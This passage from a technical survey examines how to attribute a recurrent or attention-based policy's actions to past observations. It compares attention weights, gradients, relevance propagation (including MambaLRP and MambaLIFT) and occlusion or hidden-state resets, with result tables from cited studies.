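The equal-weights test takes little compute and is often decisive. In Tutek and Šnajder's standard BiLSTMs with additive attention, equal weights lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 84.2 to 81.4 on short film-review sentences and from 95.9 to 93.6 on news articles. On hospital notes about anaemia, the score fell from 92.4 to 70.8. Attention matters more in translation, where equal weights degrade performance substantially, according to Bastings and Filippova. Results from short-text classifiers may therefore not apply to a policy that depends on attention to access its memory.

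Attention weights can be misleading about which inputs a network uses. Bastings and Filippova describe a method by Pruthi and colleagues that trains a model to put little attention weight on chosen words while still relying on them.

Bastings and Filippova think the dispute is easy to avoid. If a developer wants to know which inputs mattered, gradients, relevance propagation and occlusion address that question directly and follow the whole path from input to output, while attention weights describe one point on that path. The usual advantage of attention weights is convenience, but a gradient takes only one extra backward pass and about one line of code. They still consider the role of attention inside a network worth studying, and they accept that attention may be useful for other purposes, such as helping people do a task faster. Attribution methods also have faults, as the tanh and gate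 examples show, but changing the method can correct them, whereas attention over mixed states lacks the information needed for a correction.

### Evidence against the prediction

Attention weights can't be negative, so they don't distinguish an input that supports an action from one that counts against it. Suppose a game-playing policy advances while attending mainly to an enemy whose presence lowers the policy's score for advancing. A heatmap of the weights would make the enemy look like the reason for the advance.

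Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. For each prediction, they removed the input with the largest score in absolute value and recorded the change in the network's confidence. They counted a violation if confidence rose after they removed an input with a positive score, or fell after they removed one with a negative score. They averaged over three removal methods because any single one might confuse the network for other reasons.

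| Score | Restaurant and business reviews | News articles | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention times gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention times the gradient's sign | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention times the gradient's size | 15% | 7% | 25% |

The scores in the bottom row are all positive, like raw attention weights, so they can only do better by ranking a different input first. Some of raw attention's violations therefore come from ranking the wrong input first, and the rest come from its weights having no sign.

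Strictly, a positive weight does not indicate the direction of an input's effect, so the test penalises a common reading of attention rather than an error in the weights. The test also covers only the top-ranked input. Liu and colleagues found that lower-ranked inputs more often had the right sign, which may be why earlier tests that removed many inputs at once did not detect the problem. Adding layers to the network made violations more frequent for almost every method.

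### Correcting the weights after training

Attention times gradient works well for a simple reason. With a linear readout, and each weight treated as a free variable, the gradient of the score with respect to $\alpha_i$ is $w^\top v_i$. Multiplying by the weight gives

$$\alpha_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_i} = \alpha_i\, w^\top v_i,$$

which is the vector's exact contribution. In the opening example, this gives 0.18 and -0.5, with the right sizes and signs. With nonlinear layers after the attention, the product is only a local approximation.

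Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, compared attention with attention times gradient by removing the single word that each scored highest. In their text classifiers with additive attention, removing the top word by attention changed the decision in 8.4% of cases on average, and removing the top word by attention times gradient changed it in 11.7%. With dot-product attention, the figures were 5.4% and 8.2%. The improvement is consistent but small, and the rates are low partly because most texts contain more than one word that supports the label.

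None of this undoes the mixing of observations in the stored states. In the two-step example, with both inputs equal to 1 and a readout of 1, attention times gradient gives 0.1 to the first state and 0.9 to the second, the same as the raw weights. These scores are correct for the stored states but don't show which observations the states came from. Continuing the backward pass through the recurrence gives ordinary gradient times input, which assigns 0.82 to the first observation and 0.18 to the second.

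Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a second correction, which multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector after the layer has transformed it. This stops a large weight on a very short vector from dominating the heatmap. But a length is always positive, and in Liu and colleagues' tests this score and raw attention had the most violations of the attention-based scores.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, addresses mixing across the layers of a transformer. Let $A_l$ hold the attention weights of layer $l$, with one row for each position that reads and one column for each position it reads from. Each layer also copies every position's vector forward through a residual connection, which rollout represents with the identity matrix $I$:

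$$R = \hat A_L \cdots \hat A_2 \hat A_1, \qquad \hat A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}A_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I.$$

The product estimates how much of each input position reaches each final position. Leaving out the residual term, the same multiplication solves the two-step example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.8 & 0.2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.82 & 0.18\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second matrix is available here because the recurrence is linear. A linear recurrence can always supply such implicit attention weights, but an LSTM doesn't. Rollout accounts for mixing, but it doesn't solve the problems of size and sign because it treats all the vectors as equally large and all contributions as positive.

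Relevance propagation can replace raw attention weights as an explanation of a transformer's output. Partial LRP scores positions by the relevance that reaches the attention weights of a head, which is one of several attention units that work in parallel. Transformer attention attribution, by Chefer and colleagues, multiplies those relevances by gradients before combining the layers. A later version by the same group uses the attention weights instead of the relevances, so it needs no custom backward pass. Liu and colleagues found that this simpler version generally did best on the transformers they tested, all of which answered questions about images.

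Any such method needs a rule for handling the product $\alpha_i v_i$, in which the attention weight acts as a gate and the stored vector as a signal, so the gate problem arises here too. Suppose a policy has stored two signs, one reading north (+1) and one reading south (-1), and the current observation determines which sign applies. With weights of 0.9 on north and 0.1 on south, the score is 0.8. A method that holds the weights fixed attributes 0.9 to the north sign, -0.1 to the south sign and nothing to the observation, even though without the observation the policy would weight both signs equally and the score would be 0.

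When Jain and Wallace computed their gradients, they cut the graph at the attention weights, so the gradients show how each word affects the prediction with the attention held fixed. This is a reasonable way to study the content the layer passes on, but it leaves out how an observation affects the attention weights. For a policy, it is worth computing the attribution both with and without gradients through the weights. An observation that receives attribution only when gradients flow through the weights affects the action by changing those weights.

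### Training the encoder to keep inputs separate

The remaining approach is to train the recurrent network so that each state mostly describes its own input. Mohankumar and colleagues noticed that an LSTM's hidden states are often very similar, and added a training objective that makes them more diverse. Bastings and Filippova report that erasing states with high attention weights changed the resulting network's decisions more easily than a standard network's.

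Tutek and Šnajder explain why similar states make the weights unimportant. With a linear output layer, the final logit is a weighted average of the logits each state would produce alone. If every state alone would predict "positive" with about the same confidence, any set of weights gives that prediction. In their standard network for news articles, a single state gave the correct class a probability of 0.89 on average.

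They tried several changes to the encoder. One adds each word's input vector $e_t$ to its state, and another appends it. A third, which they call tying, penalises the distance between the two during training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t\rVert^2.$$

A fourth method also trains the network to fill in masked words, which pushes it to keep information about each word. The table gives F1 scores with additive attention and the points lost after shuffling the trained network's attention weights.

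| Task | Standard: F1 | Lost by shuffling | Tying: F1 | Lost by shuffling | Masked words: F1 | Lost by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film-review sentences | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 | 82.8 | 15.6 |
| News articles | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 | 95.2 | 6.6 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 | 91.5 | 66.0 |
| Long film reviews | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 | 87.5 | 26.5 |

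Accuracy barely drops, and the predictions depend far more on the weights. On news articles, tying also lowered the average probability from a single state to 0.62, closer to the neutral value of 0.5. Appending the input vector had little effect on most tasks, probably because the network could still use the mixed part of the state.

These results show that the weights matter more to the output, which is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. Tutek and Šnajder define a faithful weight as one that falls on words a human reader would judge relevant, which is closer to plausibility. They couldn't test for this because their datasets didn't mark the relevant words. In preliminary runs, shuffling the weights hurt the standard networks' performance less as layers were added. With three layers, it didn't hurt performance at all on the baseball and hockey posts.

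In the same study, dot-product attention always converged to equal weights under the software's default initialisation, and a wider initialisation fixed this. Flat attention in a trained policy may therefore be a training artifact, so it doesn't show that all past steps mattered equally.

Chrysostomou and Aletras change the attention output instead. They multiply each state by its attention weight and by a learned score for the corresponding word, which doesn't depend on the word's context. The simplest version raised the rate of changed decisions for attention times gradient from 11.7% to 14.0% with additive attention. For plain attention, the rate fell from 8.4% to 7.3%, so the method helps only in combination with gradients. The method also needs a fixed vocabulary, which a policy that reads camera images doesn't have.

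Tying has a more basic drawback for recurrent policies. In the two-step example, it would push the coefficient 0.8, which is the policy's memory, towards 0. This does no harm if the attention layer can read every earlier state, since the cue remains available in the state where it arrived. But if the policy acts on its latest hidden state alone, or attends only to a short window, tying penalises it for keeping information it needs. Like input-cell attention, tying can't explain an existing policy.

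### Where the question stands

The early dispute was about networks with one attention layer over recurrent states. Large language models have many layers, and researchers now usually treat raw attention as a baseline for other methods. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested the final layer's attention on 8-billion-parameter Llama and 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. They masked words at random, with probabilities based on each method's scores, and adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words.

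Attention was clearly informative in the test that kept the high-scoring words. On one model it averaged 0.493, compared with 0.427 for random scores and 0.505 for the best method. On the other it averaged 0.461, compared with 0.365 for random scores and 0.467 for the best method. In the test that removed the high-scoring words, attention did no better than chance on one model (0.768 against 0.779 for random scores) and barely better on the other (0.507 against 0.499). Attention therefore seems to find some words that are enough to support an output but miss others that also matter.

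Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with a softened form of attention, had the best average score on the removal test. No method was clearly best on the other test. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained, so the alternatives to attention are also far from perfect.

The findings from 2019 have held up in a narrower form. Attention weights carry some information about importance, but how useful they are depends on the encoder and the task. They do not reliably show which inputs determined an output, or whether an input pushed the output up or down. Combining them with gradients usually helps.

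### Attention in policies

In 2019, Mott and colleagues built a recurrent agent for Atari games with attention intended to be interpretable. An LSTM sends queries to the visual part of the network, an attention layer picks out regions of the image, and the LSTM uses what it receives to choose an action. Because all visual information passes through the attention layer, the weights are fairly good evidence of where the agent is looking. They show much less about memory, because the LSTM can act on information it received many steps earlier. The visual part is also recurrent, so even the vector for one image region can contain information from earlier frames.

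Few experiments have compared attribution scores with attention weights on an agent with built-in attention. In one that did, Chen and colleagues' Pac-Man experiment, attribution scores reconstructed the agent's actions better than its attention weights did.

Other work on attention in reinforcement learning aims at higher scores. De Dios Allegue, He and Oliehoek (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, modified UniZero, an agent that plans with a learned transformer model of its environment. Their best version adds a term to the attention score between a current position $i$ and an earlier position $j$:

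$$G_{ij} = -\frac{(i-j-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Each attention head learns its own preferred distance $\mu$ and width $\sigma$. After 100,000 steps of training on each of 26 Atari games, the mean score rose from 0.13 to 0.23, where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. A version that learned a hard cutoff on how far back to look scored 0.095, and combining the two scored 0.00. MuZero, an older agent with a recurrent model, scored 0.44 in the same comparison, so the gain doesn't show that attention is a better form of memory than recurrence for these games.

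De Dios Allegue and colleagues attribute the improvement to smoother attention to informative past events. The scores are consistent with that explanation but don't confirm it, because a preference for certain distances could also help by making the model easier to train on little data. Confirming it would take an experiment that changed the supposedly informative events and measured the effect on the agent's actions.

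The added term also makes the weights harder to interpret. With $\sigma = 1$, it multiplies the unnormalised weight of a position three places from the preferred distance by $e^{-4.5}$, or about 0.011. A heatmap of this agent's attention would show a band around $\mu$ largely because of the added term, whatever the agent had observed there.

The weights also affect the action only indirectly. They belong to a model that predicts the next state and the reward, and the agent chooses its action by running 50 simulated searches with that model. At decision time, the model's context covers only four steps. A large weight might explain part of a prediction, but explaining the action would also require tracing that weight's effect through the search.

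For a recurrent policy with attention over its past hidden states, the equal-weights test is a sensible first step. If equal weights leave the actions unchanged, the attention weights aren't worth interpreting. If the actions change, attention times gradient shows which stored states supported the action, and a full backward pass or relevance propagation traces those states to observations. If the trace in a T-maze leads back to the sign, replaying the episode with the opposite sign shows whether the turn depended on it.

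## Linear recurrences and state-space models

In some recurrent memories, the old state enters the new one only through multiplication by a coefficient:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

Here $y_t$ is the output of the memory layer, which later layers turn into action scores. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state remains, $B_t$ how the new input enters, and $C_t$ how the state maps to the output. Early state-space models use the same coefficients at every step, while a selective state-space model such as Mamba computes them from the current input. In both cases, with the coefficients held at their computed values, the output is a weighted sum of past inputs, and the weights can serve as an attribution. Unrolling an LSTM's cell state gives a similar sum, but each term also depends on the previous hidden state, so it mixes in earlier observations.

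### Why policies use linear memory

One reason to use linear recurrences is that they train quickly, because hardware can process their steps in parallel. Zhao and colleagues add that nonlinear recurrent networks are often harder to optimise. They show when a linear memory holds everything an optimal policy needs.

Consider a T-maze with several unreliable signs, each of which points to the correct side 90% of the time. The agent can track the log-odds $L_t$ that the goal lies north, and Bayes' rule updates them by addition:

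$$L_t = L_{t-1} + \log\frac{\Pr(x_t \mid \text{north})}{\Pr(x_t \mid \text{south})}.$$

Each sign for north adds 2.20 to the log-odds of north, each sign for south subtracts 2.20, and a corridor reading adds nothing. If both sides start out equally likely, two signs for north and one for south leave the log-odds at 2.20, a 90% probability of north. This is a linear recurrence with $A = 1$, and each observation's contribution is exactly the evidence it provided.

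Zhao and colleagues prove a general version for environments whose hidden state changes deterministically. If the state can also jump at random, the exact update is nonlinear because it takes the logarithm of a sum. A linear memory in which old evidence slowly decays still works well when jumps are rare. With a jump rate of $\varepsilon$, it misidentifies the state at a long-run rate of at most order $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the same order as the best possible filter.

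They also trained policies on a ring of 12 positions, where the agent observes only the strongest of four beacons and its moves sometimes slip or overshoot. Policies using a linear memory built from knowledge of the environment quickly reached high returns, although those using the exact nonlinear belief did best. S5, a state-space memory trained from scratch, did worse than the hand-built memory, even with a hidden size of 256 instead of 12.

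### Implicit attention weights

Starting from $h_0 = 0$ and writing the recurrence out gives

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{t,j} = C_t\, A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\, B_j.$$

The coefficient $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the implicit attention weight from step $j$ to step $t$. It multiplies how strongly step $j$ entered the state, how much of the state survived each later step, and how strongly the output reads what is left. Take a state with a single entry, with $A_2 = 0.5$, $A_3 = 0.9$ and $C_3 = 1$:

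| Step $j$ | $B_j$ | Input $x_j$ | Implicit attention weight | Contribution to $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.45$ | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The contributions add up to the output, 2.4. The weights add up to 1.55, so unlike ordinary attention weights, they aren't shares of a whole. Steps 1 and 2 contribute equally although one weight is twice the other, so a heatmap of the weights alone would be misleading. The weights can also be negative. With $B_2 = -1$, the weight on step 2 would be -0.9.

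In a memory with fixed coefficients, such as S5, the weight depends only on how many steps separate $j$ from $t$. A heatmap of its implicit attention would look the same in every episode, whatever the agent observed, so the weights give no information about a particular action until they are multiplied by the inputs.

Mamba's weights depend on the episode. Each channel computes a positive step size $\Delta_t$ from the current input and uses it in both $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$ and $B_t = \Delta_t S_B(x_t)$, where $A$ is a learned negative number for each entry of the state and $S_B$ is a linear layer. A large step size shrinks the old state and increases the weight on the new input, much as a GRU's update gate does.

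### Attention maps for Mamba, Griffin and RWKV

In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) derived these weights for Mamba and used them in place of a transformer's attention weights. A layer of a tiny vision Mamba has 384 sets of weights, one per channel, while a comparable transformer layer has 3, one per attention head. Ali and colleagues average the weights over the channels, which can cancel weights of opposite sign. They then combine the layers by attention rollout, or multiply the weights by gradients first to make the map specific to one class.

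A Mamba block also has a short convolution, which mixes neighbouring steps before the recurrence, and an output gate, which multiplies the recurrence's output. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) writes all three parts as matrices that depend on the input, then multiplies them to get a single set of implicit attention weights for the whole block.

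Both teams tested their maps on ImageNet by masking pixels in order of relevance and averaging the classifier's accuracy as the mask grew. Accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are masked first and slowly when they are masked last.

| Method | Most relevant first: recurrence only | Most relevant first: whole block | Least relevant first: recurrence only | Least relevant first: whole block |
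|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit attention weights | 17.3% | 13.3% | 34.0% | 47.7% |
| Attention rollout | 18.8% | 12.8% | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| Weights times gradients | 16.6% | 11.4% | 39.6% | 51.3% |

The whole-block version did better in every comparison. In a separate test of how well the maps outlined the object in an image, it scored 62.5 and the recurrence alone scored 53.2. A version with the gate but without the convolution scored only 50.6, so adding parts of the block one at a time doesn't always improve the map. This test also comes closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness.

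The same approach covers Griffin and RWKV, two other recurrent language models. Griffin's recurrence is

$$h_t = a_t \odot h_{t-1} + \sqrt{1 - a_t^2} \odot i_t \odot x_t,$$

where both $a_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ depend on the current input. RWKV instead divides its weights by their sum, so they are positive and add up to 1 until the output gate rescales them. Wolf and colleagues report perturbation tests on text for Mamba and RWKV, while for Griffin they mainly show example matrices.

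Implicit attention avoids one problem raised in the dispute over attention weights, because unrolling the recurrence already accounts for how a layer mixes its inputs. But an attribution method must still multiply each weight by its input and trace the path from the layer's output to the action.

### Three places where Mamba breaks conservation

In *MambaLRP*, a paper on relevance propagation, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) started from gradient times input and checked whether the total score going into each layer equalled the total coming out. They found three places where it didn't.

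The first is the SiLU activation function, $y = x\,\sigma(x)$. Its gradient times its input is

$$x\,\frac{dy}{dx} = x\,\sigma(x) + x^2\,\sigma'(x),$$

and the second term is surplus. At $x = 2$, the output is 1.76 but the score is 2.18. The fix is to treat $\sigma(x)$ as a constant in the backward pass, which leaves $x\,\sigma(x)$, the output itself.

The second is the recurrence, where the coefficients depend on the input. Suppose that in the scalar example the network computed $B_3 = 0.2$ as $x_3/15$. The new term in the state is then $x_3^2/15 = 0.6$, but its gradient times input is 1.2, because $x_3$ gets credit both as content and for setting its own coefficient. Treating $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants brings the score back to 0.6. Within one recurrence, these scores are the implicit attention weights multiplied by the inputs.

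The third is the output gate, which multiplies the recurrence's output $z_A$ by a second signal, $z_B$, that the block computes from the same input sequence. After the first two fixes and leaving biases aside, both factors are linear in the input, so their product is quadratic and gradient times input gives exactly twice the output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues correct this by treating half of the product as a constant:

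$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\, z_A z_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z_A z_B]_{\text{const}}.$$

This is the half rule from LSTM relevance propagation. The method also holds the scaling factor in normalisation layers constant. A researcher makes these changes in the forward code, using PyTorch's detach function to treat the chosen quantities as constants in the backward pass, and then computes gradient times input. As with LRP on an LSTM, the sum of the scores differs from the network's output by the amount the biases absorb.

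### Faithfulness against implicit attention

To compare methods, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaced parts of the input in order of relevance and tracked the logit of the predicted class. They did this once starting with the most relevant parts and once starting with the least relevant, then scored each method by the area between the two curves. Higher scores are better, and random rankings score about 0. The text results below are for a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters.

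| Method | Film reviews | Medical biographies | Sentence pairs | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | -0.04 | -1.43 | 0.08 | -0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 1.94 | 0.33 | 1.22 |
| Implicit attention, rollout | 0.45 | 2.24 | 0.29 | 2.43 |
| Implicit attention times gradients | 0.34 | 5.33 | 0.34 | 2.68 |
| LRP without the three fixes | 0.82 | 5.31 | 0.73 | 2.55 |
| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 7.08 | 0.90 | 4.72 |

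MambaLRP has the best score in every column. Plain gradient times input is no better than chance on three of the four tasks and worse than chance on the other. However, the implicit-attention rows use the recurrence-only weights and leave out the whole-block version, which did much better on images, so the comparison doesn't show how far MambaLRP is ahead of the best form of implicit attention.

Most of the gain comes from freezing the coefficients. Without it, the score fell from 4.72 to 0.14 on images and, using a smaller Mamba, from 1.98 to 0.58 on film reviews. Omitting the gate fix lowered the scores to 4.02 and 1.72, and omitting the SiLU fix lowered them to 4.62 and 1.94.

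Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the method to check what a language model uses from a long context. They hid a passkey among repeated filler sentences, asked the model to retrieve it, and checked whether the passkey's tokens received the most relevance. This can reveal that a model gives the right answer while relying on the wrong text, which can't be seen from accuracy alone. The equivalent check for a policy would be whether the relevance for a correct turn lies on the sign.

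### Why halving works at this gate

The half rule did badly in LSTMs but succeeds here, partly because both factors come from the same input sequence. The gate's share of the relevance goes back to the same inputs as the recurrence's share, so the total at the block's input is right for any split.

Relevance scores also depend on the gate's activation function. The faint marker in the cue example got a huge score because a sigmoid gate still outputs about 0.5 when the sum inside it is near zero. A SiLU gate outputs zero when its sum is zero, so the relevance it receives shrinks with the sum, and each input's share stays finite.

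Relevance is also halved less often in Mamba than it would be at an LSTM's forget gate, which acts at every time step. In Mamba, frozen coefficients carry relevance through time, and it is halved once per block regardless of episode length.

The split still affects which time steps get the credit. Suppose the scalar example's output of 2.4 passes through a gate equal to $x_3/6 = 0.5$, giving a block output of 1.2:

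| Rule at the gate | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Freeze the gate | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Half to each factor | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 1.2 |

The gate depends only on the current step, so the half rule, which splits credit equally between the gate and the value it multiplies, gives step 3 more than half of the credit. Freezing the gate gives it a quarter. For a T-maze policy, the half rule would move credit from the sign to the junction observation.

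In the experiments, halving scored 4.72 on images and 1.98 on film reviews, and freezing the gate scored 3.59 and 1.58. Freezing was worse than leaving the doubling in place. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that halving does better because it preserves the direction of the gradient. Within a single block, halving only rescales the doubled scores. In a stack of blocks, halving matters because a residual connection also carries each block's input around the block, and doubling would give the path through the block too much weight relative to this bypass.

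### What frozen coefficients leave out

Freezing $A_t$ leaves out an input's effect on what the memory keeps. Suppose $x_3$ in the scalar example also determines $A_3$, which is 0.9 when $x_3 = 3$ and 0.1 when $x_3 = 0$. With frozen coefficients, step 3 still contributes 0.6. But replacing $x_3$ with 0 lowers the output from 2.4 to 0.2, because the memory loses most of what it held. The frozen scores add up to exactly 2.4, so checking conservation wouldn't reveal the omission.

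For example, in the ring game's hand-built memory, the agent's previous action affects the memory only through $A_t$, which shifts the evidence about each position by the distance the agent moved. With frozen coefficients, the beacon readings get all the credit and the moves none, although the agent can't work out its position without knowing how far it has moved.

In a single Mamba layer, the coefficients depend only on the current step and the few steps before it that the convolution covers. A light at step 1 therefore can't determine whether the layer stores a sign at step 50. In a stack of layers, the light can affect whether the sign is stored, because the second layer's inputs carry information about the light.

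A researcher can check this directly with implicit attention weights by replacing one observation and recomputing the weights on the steps before it. In the scalar example, replacing $x_3$ lowers the weight on step 1 from 0.45 to 0.05, which shows that the original $x_3$ was preserving the older content.

### Tracing the interactions

Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, a preprint, let the coefficients receive relevance of their own. They worked with VMamba, an image classifier that scans each image in four directions. Their method explains the difference between the output for an image and the output for a reference image. For a product $ab$ with reference values $a^0$ and $b^0$ and changes $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$, the two factors receive

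$$R_a = b^0\,\Delta a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta a\,\Delta b, \qquad R_b = a^0\,\Delta b + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta a\,\Delta b.$$

In a product of two factors, each factor gets its Shapley value, which is the effect of its own change plus half of the joint effect. The term that writes to memory is a product of three factors (the step size, $B_t$ and the input), and each gets a third of the three-way effect.

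With a reference of 0 for every input, the scalar example in which $x_3$ controls $A_3$ gives these scores:

| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen coefficients | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Coefficients receive relevance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Replacing one input with 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.0 |

Step 3 now gets credit for preserving the older content. The scores still differ from the removal effects, because the removal effect of each input involved includes the full joint effect.

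On 1,000 held-out images, with pixels replaced by a mean colour, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 on the smaller VMamba and 3.81 on the larger one, compared with 3.88 and 3.72 for MambaLRP. MambaLIFT's advantage almost disappeared when blurred pixels were used instead. Its gain may also come more from the choice of reference than from the interactions it traces. MambaLIFT's results average over four noise images used as references, and on the images that Kakati and Puhan used for tuning, a single mean-colour reference gave a best score of 3.83, against 3.85 for MambaLRP. On the smaller model, MambaLIFT took at least 3.2 seconds per image and MambaLRP took 0.06, partly because MambaLIFT used higher numerical precision.

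In a high-precision check at 138 points in the smaller network, the scores added up to the explained difference with relative errors of about $10^{-15}$. But several rules passed the same test and produced different maps. For example, one rule carried relevance through time with the reference value of $A_t$ instead of the midpoint between the reference and actual values, and its map had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the midpoint rule's map.

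Kakati and Puhan then reset individual parts of the network to their reference values and compared the change in the output with the relevance assigned to those parts. For the input content written to memory, the rank correlation was between 0.29 and 0.39, depending on the reference. For the coefficients taken together, it was between -0.12 and -0.01, so their relevance didn't predict how much resetting them would change the output.

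MambaLIFT's attribution to memory as a whole was further from the measured effect. With noise references, it attributed 30% of the output difference to information carried from one scan step to the next. Blocking that information should then have lowered the class score, but it raised the score by an average of 29% of the output difference. When the image differed only very slightly from the reference, the attributed relevance matched the effect of the intervention to within 0.14%. The mismatch therefore comes from large changes passing through a nonlinear network. A conserved score for a policy's memory could be wrong in the same way about the effect of erasing that memory.

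## Removing observations and altering the hidden state

Kakati and Puhan's memory scores added up correctly, but blocking the memory moved the output in the opposite direction from what the scores implied. A more direct method is to remove an observation, or change the hidden state, and run the policy again. This usually takes much more computation than a backward pass, but it needs no gradients or rule for dividing credit at a gate, so it works the same way for an LSTM, a GRU or Mamba.

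### The procedures and what they cost

One forward pass here means running the policy once over a recorded sequence of $T$ steps.

1. Replay the recording unchanged, and save the action score and the hidden state at every step. This takes one pass.
2. Occlude one past observation. Replace it with its reference, keep all the others, and record the change in the action score. Nothing before the replaced step changes, so the replay can start from the saved state. Testing every step takes about $T/2$ passes.
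3. Occlude a span of $w$ neighbouring observations, in case the same evidence lasts for several steps. Spans that don't overlap take about $T/(2w)$ passes in total.
4. Reset the hidden state at a chosen step to its initial value and replay the rest. In an LSTM, reset the cell state too. Trying every step takes about $T/2$ passes.
5. Replace the state with one from a matched episode, in which the past differs but the present observation is the same. This takes one more pass to record the second episode, then about $T/2$ passes to try every step.
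6. Repeat the changes that mattered in rollouts, using the same random numbers with and without the change, and compare the actions and the return. Each change takes a new episode for every random seed, plus the simulator's own computation.

Occluding each observation in turn in a 1,000-step recording takes about 500 passes, while a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. The occluded copies are independent, so a researcher can run many in one batch. Rollouts are harder to speed up. Testing 20 changes with 30 seeds each takes 600 episodes, plus 30 unaltered ones for comparison.

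In the cue example, resetting the cell at any corridor step lowers the final output from 0.264 to 0, while resetting it before the cue changes nothing. Transplanting the cell state from an episode with a south cue changes the output to -0.264. The transplant shows that the state holds the direction at that step, but only occluding step 1 shows which observation it came from.

### Why removal effects don't add up to the output

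The content $s$ and the marker $m$ arrive together at the cue step. Setting $s$ to 0 lowers the output by 0.264, and setting $m$ to 0 lowers it by 0.262. The two effects add up to 0.526, twice the output, because removing either input eliminates nearly all of the output.

To see where the extra comes from, start with both inputs at their reference and add them back:

$$y(s,m) - y(0,0) = e_s + e_m + e_{sm}.$$

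Here $e_s$ and $e_m$ are the effects of adding each input alone, and $e_{sm}$ is the joint effect, which appears only when both are present. Removing $s$ eliminates $e_s + e_{sm}$, and removing $m$ eliminates $e_m + e_{sm}$, so the sum of the removal effects counts the joint effect twice. With redundant evidence, such as two readings of the same sign that pass through $\tanh(3(a+b))$, the joint effect is negative and the removal effects sum to nearly zero.

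| Inputs | Output | Each input alone | Joint effect | Removal effects | Sum of removal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue content and marker | 0.264 | 0.002 and 0 | 0.262 | 0.264 and 0.262 | 0.526 |
| Two readings of one sign | 1.000 | 0.995 and 0.995 | -0.990 | 0.005 and 0.005 | 0.010 |

Methods that divide credit give each input a share of the score, so they have to split the joint effect between the inputs. Shapley values, for example, split it equally. Removal measures what the policy would do without one input, such as whether the agent would still have turned north without the marker, and those effects don't have to add up. Occlusion and integrated gradients can therefore disagree about a gated observation without either being wrong.

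### A sequence with a hole in it

The main weakness of removing an observation is that the resulting sequence may be unlike any in training, as when 000 replaces the sign in Bakker's T-maze. A strange patch affects one computation in an image classifier, but a strange observation in a recurrent policy also changes the hidden state. The next step's gates depend on that state, so the error carries into every later state.

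Resetting a recurrent policy's memory can greatly reduce its success rate. *DRAM* (2026) describes a robot policy with recurrent memory that succeeded in 99.0% of episodes on a set of manipulation tasks. Resetting the memory every 8, 32 or 128 frames lowered this to between 73% and 76%, and resetting it every 256 frames lowered it to 91.3%. A baseline without the recurrent memory succeeded in 96.0%. The memory therefore added 3 points to the success rate, but resetting it every 128 frames or more often lowered the rate by at least 23. The trained policy may have used its memory for information that the current frame also shows, or the reset states may have disrupted it, and the success rates can't distinguish these explanations.

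*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) reports the same pattern for an agent that combines a recurrent summary with a buffer of recent experience. When the summary was cleared at every boundary, the agent did much worse on a counting task and a long maze task than a version trained without a summary. Its buffer was intact, but it didn't switch to the strategy the other version had learned. A drop in performance after a reset shows that the policy tested depended on its state, but not how much memory the task needs.

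Removing memory can also improve performance. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that emptying one robot policy's memory bank raised its success rate from 10.2% to 18.4%. A memory bank stores entries separately, while a recurrent hidden state compresses them, but both can hold misleading information. If a reset improves the return, the policy was still using its memory, but in a way that hurt performance.

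The error doesn't always last. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied plain recurrent, GRU and Mamba policies that repeated the same maze or game level many times without a memory reset. The hidden states settled into closed loops. When they disturbed the state, it soon returned to the loop. Tiny differences between paired runs shrank on average over 1,000 steps, whereas they grew in randomly initialised networks.

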